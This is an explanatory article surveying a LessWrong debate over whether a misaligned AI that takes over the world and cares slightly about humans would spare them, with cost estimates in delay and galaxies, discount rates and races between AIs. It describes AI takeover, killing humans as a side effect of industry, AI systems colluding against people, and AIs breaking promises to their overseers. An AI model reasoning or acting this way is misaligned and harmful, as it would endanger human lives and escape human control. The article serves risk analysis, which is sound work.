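# Would an AI that cares slightly about humanity keep only a few humans alive?

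## What does it mean for an AI to care slightly, and what could happen to humans?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Many researchers who study the risks of AI worry that misaligned systems could one day become capable enough to take control of the world. Some writers expect that everyone would then die. Others expect that an AI with even a slight concern for humans would let them live, because sparing them would use up very little of what it had gained. Most of this debate has taken place since 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

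Suppose an AI holds all power on Earth and its spacecraft can eventually reach a great many galaxies. Its main aims have nothing to do with people, but it has a small wish that humans survive, and it would give up one billionth of everything it could obtain to satisfy that wish. That billionth is far more than eight billion people need to live well, so the AI might keep everyone alive. An AI willing to give up the same billionth might instead keep only a few thousand people or a store of human genomes, if either satisfied the wish just as well, or it might put the resources to another use and leave nobody alive.

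Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the exchange in 2023 with several posts, including *But why would the AI kill us?*, which explained why an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied in the comments that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that the main question was whether it would care about them a tiny amount. Soares thought that instilling even this much care would be almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. On 23 September 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which likened asking for Earth's share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky was answering people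 who expected the size of the solar system to keep humanity safe, and he left the question of whether an AI would care about humans for a separate argument. The next day another member of LessWrong reposted the exchange between Soares and Christiano, hoping to advance it. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025 according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its online *Resources for Chapter 5* lists among its central points that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. While readers argued over the book, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He had first drafted the notes to explain why he expected more deaths than someone else did, but he also found it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

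### Takeover, weak care and the care weight

An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over Earth's future by means other than deals that they keep. This is close to the definition in Greenblatt's notes, which excludes cases where a human group seizes power using obedient AI systems, or where digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. In those cases somebody with human origins still has bargaining power, whereas after a takeover nobody does, so people live only if the AI has a reason to keep them alive.

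Greenblatt and Soares agree that if an AI had no reason at all to keep humans alive, everyone would die, most likely as a side effect of industrial expansion. This means very fast growth of factories, energy capture and spacecraft, which could boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for material even if the AI had no hostility towards people. Their dispute is therefore about AI systems that care slightly about humans.

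Weak care is a motive to preserve humans that is very small compared with the AI's other aims. It could come from the AI's own preferences, for instance because humans featured so heavily in its training. It could also come from an expectation of payment. Greenblatt gives weight to the possibility that other powerful beings, such as aliens the AI later meets, would compensate it for keeping humans alive. He includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

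An AI's care weight, *w*, measures the strength of its motive to preserve humans. It is the largest fraction of its reachable resources that the AI would give up to do so. Reachable resources are all the matter and energy that spacecraft launched now could ever reach. If some way of preserving humans requires giving up a fraction *c* of these resources, the AI is willing to do it when *c* is no greater than *w*. For the AI in the opening example, *w* is one billionth. Greenblatt uses "slight caring" for values between about one trillionth and one billionth, and he treats anything above one thousandth as a large motive.

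The number *w* is the most an AI would give up for humans. If it would use up to a billionth of its resources but can get what it wants with a trillionth, it has no reason to use more, and what it wants may fall well short of everybody's survival. An AI can also prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them and still have a *w* of zero, if it would always rather have the extra resources. Greenblatt calls this attitude a slight preference, and reserves "caring" for a willingness to make real sacrifices. Whether an advanced AI would be likely to care in this sense is disputed.

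Christiano had proposed a related measure in his replies to Soares. He informally defined an agent's kindness as the share of its resources that it would spend on helping existing agents get what they want, when those agents are too weak to repay the help or punish its absence. For example, a kind person wants actual cows to get what they want, whereas a person who merely enjoys the look of cows might do better with some improved cow-shaped object. Christiano guessed that the kindness of humanity as a whole is well above one millionth. Soares doubted this, and he preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other connotations.

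In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano converted these fractions into money. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for all of humanity together. That implies a world income of roughly $100 trillion, so a billionth is about $100,000 a year and a millionth is about $100 million. Christiano remarked that most societies would spend far more than $100 a year on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist. The comparison shows how little a trillionth is to its owner, but not how likely an AI is to care slightly about humanity, since it is based on human habits.

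Kindness in Christiano's sense is also narrower than weak care. It is a form of person-directed care, meaning that the AI cares about each human alive now, so every death goes against what it wants. An AI might instead have species-directed care, where it wants humanity, or something like it, to exist, regardless of who the humans are. Such an AI could have a care weight of one billionth and still have no kindness as Christiano defines it.

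### What could happen to the people alive at the time

In the mildest outcome, Earth stays livable because the AI limits the damage its industry does here or builds mostly elsewhere in space. People keep their bodies, homes and the natural world, but lose any say over the rest of the universe. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another of the book's online pages, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this loss as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, with humanity confined to a terrarium when it could have settled the stars. The outcome might still look tolerable to somebody who mainly wants to go on living with family and friends.

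The AI could also move everyone into shelters instead of preserving the planet. In Greenblatt's version, it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while people stay alive inside. All eight billion could survive, but they would lose nearly every place and living thing they had known, and they would depend on the AI's machinery for air and food.

The AI might also upload people, scanning their brains and either running them as software or storing them unrun. The body is gone, and what else the person has lost depends partly on the old philosophical question of whether a running copy of someone's mind is still that person, and partly on what the AI does with the software. It could give the uploads a comfortable simulated world or pause them indefinitely. As an illustration rather than a prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that puts everyone's digitised brain into a simulation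 and then leaves them alone. In their scenario, the first uploads to master the environment rule it as dictators until the stars die out.

Another possible outcome is a remnant population, a small group of humans whom the AI deliberately keeps alive after most people have died. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* compares this to the fate of horses, noting that a small number stayed useful after machines took over the work, while others survived because particular people loved them. If an AI kept 8,000 humans, one person in a million would live. Humanity would continue, but for almost everyone the result would be the same as extinction. The survivors would have lost nearly everyone they knew, and the AI would decide how many of them there should be and how they lived.

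The AI might instead keep nobody alive and store records such as genomes, frozen embryos, brain scans or written descriptions. It could later use them for a restart, which means creating or reviving humans after the living population has died. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. A restart might bring back a particular person who died if the AI had their brain scan, but a genome would only produce a new person with the same genes.

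Last is extinction with nothing kept, so that no human lives and nobody could make one from what remains.

This order runs from mild to severe for most people, but not all. One reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that most people would choose a bare shelter over a simulation with a much higher standard of living. Another thought that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Greenblatt adds that outcomes worse than death are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could also alter the people it preserves, keeping a version of humanity edited to its own taste, much as conservation-minded humans might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. An AI gives up more by leaving Earth livable than by building shelters, and more by building shelters than by keeping uploads, so slight care may be enough for one of these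 outcomes but not another.

### Who counts as dead

Suppose an AI scans every living brain without asking, destroys the bodies as its factories spread, and years later runs the scans in a pleasant simulated world. Writers who accept these facts can still disagree about whether anyone survived.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an upload made without consent as a death only if the person would, on reflection, object to the upload or to what happens to them afterwards. If most people uploaded this way would come to accept their new condition, most have survived. Greenblatt agreed with a commenter that an upload that is paused and never run again is dead. He also counts it as a death if the AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. An AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would therefore have killed everyone, even if their bodies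 were still alive.

Soares counts the scanned people as dead. Replying to another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without something he would squarely call death, such as a fire that consumes the bodies of you and everyone you love. He also does not count it as survival if the AI cares about something roughly human and builds an optimised facsimile. This was partly because people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know why it would not simply leave them alone, he said, and the prospect of an alien zoo does not answer that question. He granted that leaving out stored brain scans could mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote. He also agreed that "die" would be the wrong word for a humanity confined to the solar system with primitive technology.

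Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in this universe being dead, in his sense of the word, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He excludes cases where humans knowingly choose to end their own line. He also doesn't count humans whom the AI later simulates or creates if they are not really "downstream of currently living humans", so a population that an AI designs from general knowledge of human biology would not avert extinction. Children grown from embryos that living people left behind are harder to classify, because they do come from those people, although everyone alive at the takeover would still be dead.

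The table applies these definitions to the six outcomes.

| Outcome | Who has died, by Greenblatt's definition | Is humanity extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth left livable | Nobody | No |
| Everyone in shelters | Nobody, unless the AI remakes people against their will | No |
| Everyone uploaded | Those who would object on reflection, and those whose scans never run | Only if that includes everyone |
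| Remnant population | Everyone outside the remnant | No |
| Records only | Everyone, except people revived from their own scans who accept it | Yes, unless such revivals happen; embryos are a borderline case |
| Nothing kept | Everyone | Yes |

An AI could cause human extinction without "killing" anyone, depending on how the terms are defined. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt said that an AI does not "kill" people if it lets everyone live out a normal lifespan and merely fails to continue civilisation after that. Under his later definition, this could count as extinction, since the last person would die well within 300 years.

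*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not mean "everyone dies" in their book's title as a statement of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, and they regard survival as a niche scenario. If an AI kept a few thousand people alive, the title would be literally false, but nearly everyone would still be dead.

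Whether uploads count as deaths affects some forecasts more than others. Greenblatt says that his estimates would change little if he counted every upload without informed consent as a death, because he thinks that an AI with some care for humans would probably respect their wish to keep their bodies, which would take few extra resources. One of his commenters considered uploading or storage much likelier than physical survival, so much of that commenter's forecast depends on the definition. The same commenter pointed out that even consent may be hard to judge, because an AI could control the options. If people had to choose between death, a modest physical life and a simulated life a thousand times richer, most might well choose the simulation.

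## How much would it cost an AI to spare everyone?

Greenblatt and Christiano both think that sparing everyone would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could reach. They start from how the AI's industry would kill people if it took no precautions, because the AI would lose only what it takes to prevent those deaths.

### How industry would kill people as a by-product

An AI indifferent to people would build factories that build more factories, so its output would keep doubling. Heat would probably be the first danger. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is warmer. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, which is tiny compared with the 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. After about nine doublings from that level, the machines' heat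 would equal roughly a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would eventually rise by about 7°C. After twelve or thirteen doublings, the machines would heat Earth as much as the Sun does, and the rise would be about 55°C. One more doubling would bring the average surface temperature above the boiling point of water. These figures follow from the law that the heat a body radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. They leave out the extra warming from water vapour, so the real rise would probably be larger.

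How soon this happens depends on how fast the AI's industry doubles. It would reach the 7°C mark in about nine years if it doubled every year, and in about nine months if it doubled every month. At 2 per cent annual growth, the same rise would take about three centuries. The oceans take years to warm, but if output doubled every month, this delay would give people only a few more months. The calculation assumes that the energy is new to Earth's surface, such as energy from nuclear fusion or from satellites that beam sunlight down. An AI could add less heat by covering the ground with solar panels, but the panels would take the land and light that crops and forests need.

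The AI might also use the biosphere as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that living things hold a lot of energy. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth holds about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second, so it may seem that an AI with access to the Sun would leave the biosphere alone.

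Soares replies that a completely indifferent AI will harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to harvest. The extra energy could help the AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved too far away. Christiano agrees that the energy would speed the AI up slightly, but he considers this negligible compared with the time it would save by not preserving the climate.

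Later, the AI might surround the Sun with collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe one way to do this in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit as new solar collectors, which then power more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the machines would use up all of Mercury in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

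Soares says that even if the AI did not burn the biosphere, the biosphere would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun. How cold Earth became would depend on where the waste heat went. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would re-emit much of the energy as infrared radiation, and some of this would warm the planet. But plants cannot grow on infrared light, so people would lose their food either way. Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a much more important danger than the enclosure of the Sun, and a more plausible one.

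Finally, the AI might want the material that Earth is made of. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. An AI that had already captured most of the Sun's output would have enough energy to do that.

### Why the main cost is delay

Eight billion people using ten kilowatts each, about what an American uses now, would need roughly two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI with industry across the solar system could supply this while giving up almost nothing. But people would be in danger much earlier, while most of the industry was still on Earth, and protecting them then might mean expanding its industry more slowly.

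In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that this lost time makes up most of the cost. He thinks keeping everyone physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano had also guessed a delay closer to a month than a year. He thought people with MIRI's views, which he found implausible on this point, should expect a delay of only hours or days.

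One commenter suspected that the delay could be much longer, because an AI that wanted to spare Earth would have to start building on the Moon and then on Mercury. Greenblatt answered that the AI could spare people without sparing Earth. It could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to shelter everybody, then build the shelters and move people in, pausing any work that would kill those still outside. Once everyone was safe, it could finish expanding and improve the shelters as it gained resources. The AI would lose only the time it spent paused, which Greenblatt again put at probably under a month, at least if AI progress was fast.

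The shelters would be much easier to build if the AI grew first. By the time waste heat was about to warm Earth by 7°C, the AI would be using around 500 times as much energy as humanity does today, so housing eight billion people would take only a small part of its capacity. If it built the shelters early enough, it might hardly need to pause. Moving everyone within a month would mean moving about 270 million people a day, about twenty times as many as airlines carry now, although many shelters could be close to where people already live. People who hid or resisted would take longer to bring in. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano supports his figure with an engineering plan, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort, so the one-month estimate is best read as an informed guess.

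If an AI has no rivals, pausing for a month would put it only a month behind, even during rapid growth. The Sun's limited energy output caps growth within the solar system, and the AI would reach that cap and send out its spacecraft a month late. An AI in a race, however, might lose most of its share to a competitor that did not pause.

Leaving Earth livable would take longer than building shelters, since the AI would have to grow more in space. Greenblatt puts this delay at under three years and probably under one. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan shows that an AI could in principle enclose the Sun without using any of Earth's material. Their 31 years would be a much longer delay than Greenblatt expects, but they deliberately chose cautious assumptions, including the five-year wait for each batch of collectors.

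The cost would also rise if the AI cared about other animals. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that animals far outnumber humans, and that the AI would have to untangle the ecosystems in which animals depend on one another. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about what humans want, but he accepted the point.

### What a month or a year is worth

The AI loses resources if it delays, because the universe's expansion is speeding up. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and some that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach if it leaves next year. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we can still influence, which is everything that light leaving Earth now could ever reach. It is a sphere centred on Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured at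 the universe's present scale.

The radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so when the radius falls by a tiny fraction, the volume falls by three times that fraction:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 part in 5.5 billion

This agrees with the yearly loss of "about one part in five billion" that Ord (2020) gives in *The precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future. In the later paper, Ord says that about three galaxies move out of reach each year. Together with the fraction above, this implies that about 17 billion galaxies are still within reach. The figure of three a year is an average, because galaxies in the same cluster are lost together.

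The table converts delays into resources and compares them with Greenblatt's guesses.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost, on average | What the delay might pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | Uploading everyone, at Greenblatt's lowest figure |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 0.25 | Shelters for everyone, probably |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 | Shelters for everyone, very likely; a livable Earth, probably |
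| 3 years | 1 in 1.8 billion | 9 | A livable Earth, at Greenblatt's upper figure |
| 5.5 years | 1 in a billion | 17 | More than any of these options should need |

An AI with a care weight of one billionth would therefore accept a delay of up to about five and a half years. Greenblatt says that leaving Earth livable would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, which fits his limit of three years. If leaving Earth livable delayed the AI by 31 years, the AI would lose about one part in 180 million of its resources, or some 90 galaxies. An AI with that care weight would refuse to do this, but it could still provide shelters.

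An AI with a care weight of one trillionth would accept a delay of only two days. It would save everyone only if it could finish nearly all of the work before its industry became dangerous. Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of total resources by killing people, which corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years.

Spacecraft would travel more slowly than light, so they would reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, 760 million at 80 per cent and 116 million at 50 per cent. Their totals are also lower than Ord's because they count only bright galaxies. But the fraction lost each year stays about the same, because slower probes reach a smaller sphere whose edge also moves inwards more slowly. At 99 per cent of the speed of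 light, a year's delay would lose less than one of their bright galaxies. In their plan, each probe flies straight to its target galaxy rather than hopping from one to the next, so a month's delay at launch would not grow during later stages of the journey.

Delay also lets stars burn more fuel before the AI's probes reach them, but a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes only about a ten-billionth of its lifetime. Ord warns that his limits assume the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists accept but have not settled. If it does not, fewer galaxies may slip out of reach and the AI could lose less by waiting.

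In *The precipice*, Ord uses the yearly loss to argue that humanity has no need to rush into space, because "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". An AI that judged losses in the same way would consider a month's delay a very small loss. But a quarter of a galaxy contains tens of billions of stars, and some writers doubt that an AI would ignore a loss of that size just because it owned so much else.

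### Whether uploads would be much cheaper

Greenblatt suggests in his notes that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less, compared with up to a billionth for preserving Earth. A commenter thought even this understated the gap, because keeping people alive generation after generation seemed to require vastly more resources than storing their scans and running them only if somebody offered to trade for them.

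Greenblatt replied that for a patient AI, supporting people over the long run is a tiny burden compared with the delay at the start. Both shelters and uploads require the AI to gather people first. It then has to keep them safe until they are inside the shelters, or scan them before they die. He thought the two delays would be comparable, although he still expected shelters to be a greater burden at the start. The commenter accepted that the main questions were how long the delay would be and how much the AI would mind the loss of resources.

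This reply suggests that uploading everyone would take more than the trillionth of resources given in the original notes. A trillionth allows for only two days of delay, and to scan eight billion people in that time, an AI would have to scan about 46,000 brains every second. It could do much of the scanning before it needed to pause, but it could also build shelters in advance. If Greenblatt's reply is right, an AI with enough resources to upload everyone would often have enough to keep them alive in their bodies, and would save little by choosing uploads.

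### Giving people a star, or Earth's sunlight

Leaving the whole Sun to humanity would use only a tiny fraction of the resources an AI could reach in the long run. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the visible universe contains about 5 × 10²² stars. According to Ord, we could still affect slightly less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see, which leaves roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars. One star is therefore about 5 parts in 10²² of what the AI could reach. Greenblatt estimated that giving people an entire star after a few decades would use far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources.

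On the same figures, more than 10,000 stars become unreachable every second. An AI that gave humanity the Sun forever would lose no more than it would by delaying its expansion by a ten-thousandth of a second. This assumes that the AI no longer needs the Sun to launch its probes and has no preference for resources near Earth.

Earth's share of sunlight is smaller still. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres, so it catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's comparison with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune is based on this fraction.

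The fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth is about as large as the fraction of everything within reach that the AI would lose by waiting two and a half years, but the sunlight comes from only one star. To compare the two losses, suppose the AI uses all of the Sun's power to launch its probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that this would take up to six hours if the machinery each probe delivers weighs 30 grams, and up to 11,400 years if it weighs 500 tonnes. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen the six-hour launch by about ten millionths of a second and the 11,400-year launch by less than three minutes.

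Leaving a gap in the collectors to let sunlight through would not save anyone if the AI's factories had already overheated Earth. But if the AI had kept Earth livable until then, it would give up almost nothing more by leaving the gap.

### Would planning around people waste too much computation?

Some readers think these estimates leave out a much larger burden. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that being nice to people takes far more resources than it seems, and linked to an argument about computation. According to this argument, almost every problem becomes harder once people are part of it, just as a game is harder to solve with more players and a model is harder to run with more variables. An AI that had to allow for people would lose useful simplifications at every level, from the design of its computer chips to its plans for the solar system. This burden would last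 as long as people existed, and would be heaviest at the start, when people were largest relative to the AI.

How serious this is depends on how far the extra work spreads. Suppose that planning around people slowed a ten-year expansion in the solar system by 1 per cent. The AI would launch its probes about five weeks late and lose roughly one part in 50 billion of its resources. If planning around people instead used up 1 per cent of the AI's computation everywhere and for ever, the loss would be ten million times what an AI with a care weight of one billionth would accept. But the extra work seems unlikely to spread that far. A computer in another galaxy would have no people near it, so the AI could design it without taking them into account. Closer to home, once people are in shelters or on a protected Earth, the AI would only need to treat those places as off limits in most of its plans.

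Another commenter in the same thread, answering Soares's claim that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, considered an arrangement that would use far more resources. The AI could assign each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the person's home and the local machinery. The commenter thought this would take little energy compared with what people's bodies need, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards would be copies of systems the AI already used elsewhere, so it would not have to design them specially.

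Greenblatt takes a milder version of the worry seriously. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims that have little to do with the rest of their work, even when those aims require few resources, partly because somebody has to give them time and attention. An AI might likewise be willing to use resources to save people but never get around to it. He considers this plausible but unlikely, and suggests that an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed than a human organisation to attend to such aims.

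### Could the same matter do something better?

Another objection is that an AI could make computers from the matter people use. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes estimated that an advanced computer could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that weight in supporting material, a computer made from the same material could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second. The commenter estimated that all of today's computers would need about three billion years to do as much, and concluded that a misaligned AI would not keep people in biological form.

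The estimate looks too high for a lower bound. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature always releases a small amount of heat. If every operation erased one bit, the computer made from a single person's share of matter would give off more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could avoid this only with computers that erased almost nothing, or some other design far beyond present technology.

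Even if the estimate is right, it does not change the fraction of its resources that the AI would give up. If a kilogram on Earth could perform 10³⁵ operations per second, so could a kilogram anywhere else, and the AI would have vastly more matter elsewhere. At 8,000 kilograms each, eight billion people would use 64 trillion kilograms, about the mass of an asteroid four kilometres across. That is a much smaller share of the total than the AI would lose by delaying for one second.

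The readers who replied to the commenter discussed values instead of the arithmetic. One noted that the argument, if it worked, would also apply to what they themselves would want after careful reflection, so they too would prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt asked what humans would do if they met aliens who wanted to keep living on their planet rather than have it turned into computers. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad as killing the aliens, and thought it reasonably plausible that an AI would show people the same respect.

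## When would an AI be in too much of a hurry to spare people?

The low estimates of what it would take to spare everyone assume that the AI is patient and has no rivals. An AI would lose far more from a month's pause if it strongly preferred having things now, or if it had a competitor that would not wait.

### How impatience raises the price of a pause

An agent's discount rate is the yearly rate at which it values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. At a rate of 1 per cent, an AI would value a benefit that comes next year about 1 per cent less than one that comes today. Suppose that sparing people postpones everything the AI wants by *t* years. If *r* is its discount rate and *g* is the yearly loss of reachable resources, the share of its total value that it loses is about

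(*r* + *g*) × *t*

The AI spares people if its care weight, *w*, is larger than the formula's result. For a patient AI, a given share of its resources is worth the same share of its total value. An impatient AI puts little value on galaxies it will reach only in millions of years, so *w* here has to mean the share of total value it would give up. The formula is a simple illustration, and neither Greenblatt nor Christiano proposed it. It works only when the result is small, and it assumes the AI gets nothing it wants during the pause.

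The table applies the formula to a pause of one month, with *g* at Ord's rounded figure of one part in five billion.

| Discount rate per year | Time for a benefit to lose half its value | Care weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.7 in 100 billion |
| 0.0000012% | 58 million years | 1 in a billion |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 70 years | 1 in 1,200 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1 in 120 |

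Greenblatt warns in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that slight care would not be enough if a month's delay lost the AI "much more than 1 part in a million". That corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year. An AI with that rate would be far more patient than governments, which often use rates of a few per cent to assess public projects. An AI that gave humanity a weight of only one billionth would have to be a thousand times more patient still to spare people.

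At a discount rate of 1 per cent, an AI with a care weight of one billionth would wait about three seconds to spare people. With a care weight of one millionth, it would wait just under an hour. With a care weight of one thousandth, where Greenblatt's "large" motives begin, it would wait five weeks. Building shelters in advance could shorten the delay needed to spare people, but is very unlikely to cut it to three seconds.

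### Where impatience could come from

The AI might value things less the later they come. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano listed high discount rates among the preferences that could lead an AI to kill people, because it would not want to delay settling space. Many training methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, although a system trained this way may not end up discounting the future at the same rate. If it did, it would have little reason to become more patient, because by its current aims that would mean giving up things it wants soon for later things it hardly values.

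Fear of losing power would have the same effect. If an AI expects a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control, whether to a rival or through a fault in its own systems, it has reason to discount next year's benefits by 1 per cent. In Growiec and Prettner's (2025) model of human discounting, the risk of human extinction is a necessary part of the discount rate, but people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children. People who face a greater threat of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. An AI could likewise copy itself to guard against losing one machine, but the copies would not help if a rival destroyed them all.

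Danger gives the AI a reason to hurry only if pausing would increase it. An AI with a care weight of one billionth would refuse any pause that added more than one chance in a billion of losing everything. But it could keep defending itself while holding back the factories that were overheating Earth, so a pause might add very little danger.

Greenblatt also notes that several preferences other than ordinary impatience could act like a high discount rate. Wanting something done by a deadline could have this effect. Suppose an AI wants to make as much of something as it can within ten years, and its output doubles every month until the end. If it pauses for a month to spare people, it misses the last doubling and finishes with half as much. So it would pause only if it cared about people at least as much as it cared about half of what it could otherwise make.

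### Would an impatient AI bother to take over?

Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially if much of the value has faded by the time the takeover is complete. It would also be more likely to accept a deal from humans, presumably because a deal could benefit the AI sooner.

The argument that an impatient AI wouldn't bother with a takeover is strongest when the AI is very impatient and the takeover is slow. A five-year takeover would halve the value of winning only at a discount rate of about 14 per cent a year. But an AI with a care weight of one billionth would refuse to pause for a month to spare people at a rate about ten million times lower. Anywhere between those rates, it would be too impatient to spare people but patient enough to find a takeover worthwhile. A faster takeover widens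 the range. An AI with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year that could seize power in a month would lose less than a thousandth of the value of winning to the delay.

Deals also look less attractive to an AI that expects to win. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers AI systems that gain less and less from each additional unit of resources. Such a system can prefer a fairly small offer to a risky takeover. In one example, an AI with an even chance of success would settle for much less than half the universe. An AI with better odds would demand much more. Suppose the value an AI gets grows with the square root of its resources, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. At even odds it would accept a quarter of the total, but with a 99 per cent chance of success it would hold out for 98 per cent.

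In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses a related approach in which developers grant an AI's unintended wishes when they are easy to satisfy, so that it has less reason to misbehave. Redwood thinks this could help with AI systems that are not yet very powerful, but warns that there would still be a high risk of systems vastly more powerful than humanity taking control.

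Humans would also need to trust the AI to keep its side of a deal. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers them a significant share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against accepting, because the AI probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. They have in mind an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. A very impatient AI might keep a deal if it had already received its share and cared little about what came later, but a mildly impatient one would not have that reason to keep it.

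### Races between AI systems

A perfectly patient AI could still be in a hurry if it had rivals. Christiano thought that powerful AI systems in conflict might have to develop fast, or seize resources from humans, to win. Moving a few days faster would barely change the total they could obtain in the long run, but it could give one of them a much larger share. In 2023 he considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, more likely than an AI not caring about people at all.

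Suppose two AI systems have equally large industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to the size of those industries. If neither pauses, each gets half. If one pauses for a month to shelter people, its rival's industry becomes twice as large as its own, and it gets only a third of the total. That is a third less than it would otherwise have had, a loss 20 billion times what a patient AI without rivals would lose. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by more than 2 per cent. Caring slightly about humanity would not come close to justifying either loss.

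If two AI systems both pause, each still gets half and loses only about one part in 60 billion. If both cared slightly about people, they would therefore have good reason to agree to pause together. If only one cared, it could compensate the other for this tiny loss. But each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, because an AI that secretly carried on for the month would end up with a third more than its half.

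Readers of *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about how well AI systems would coordinate. One thought they could agree to divide the universe, unless their preferences were directly opposed, and forget to include humanity. Another saw no clear reason why AI systems would coordinate more easily than humans do. A third expected them to act together against humans while still competing among themselves, much as colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other. Such coordination would help people only if the AI systems also agreed to pause to spare them.

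One AI might be enough to start a race. Greenblatt points out that some AI systems may not want a fast industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. If several share power and at least one wants the expansion, it will go ahead unless the others reach an agreement with that AI or fight it. One of his commenters added that rivals would also rush the takeover itself, since each would worry that another might move first.

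Soares did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. A decisive advantage would keep any such fight short, and he suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain one. An AI that had beaten its rivals would lose very little by pausing to spare people.

The length of the race therefore matters. In an industry that doubled every month, waste heat would become dangerous after about nine months. If the race ended after two months, neither side would have had to choose between its growth and a livable climate, although people might already have died in the fighting. If it lasted more than a year, both sides would probably face that choice. Fast progress does not guarantee a short race, because several systems could advance at about the same speed. One commenter expected AI to go from human-level ability to superintelligence in less than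 six months, but still thought the chance of several competing groups might be as high as 80 per cent.

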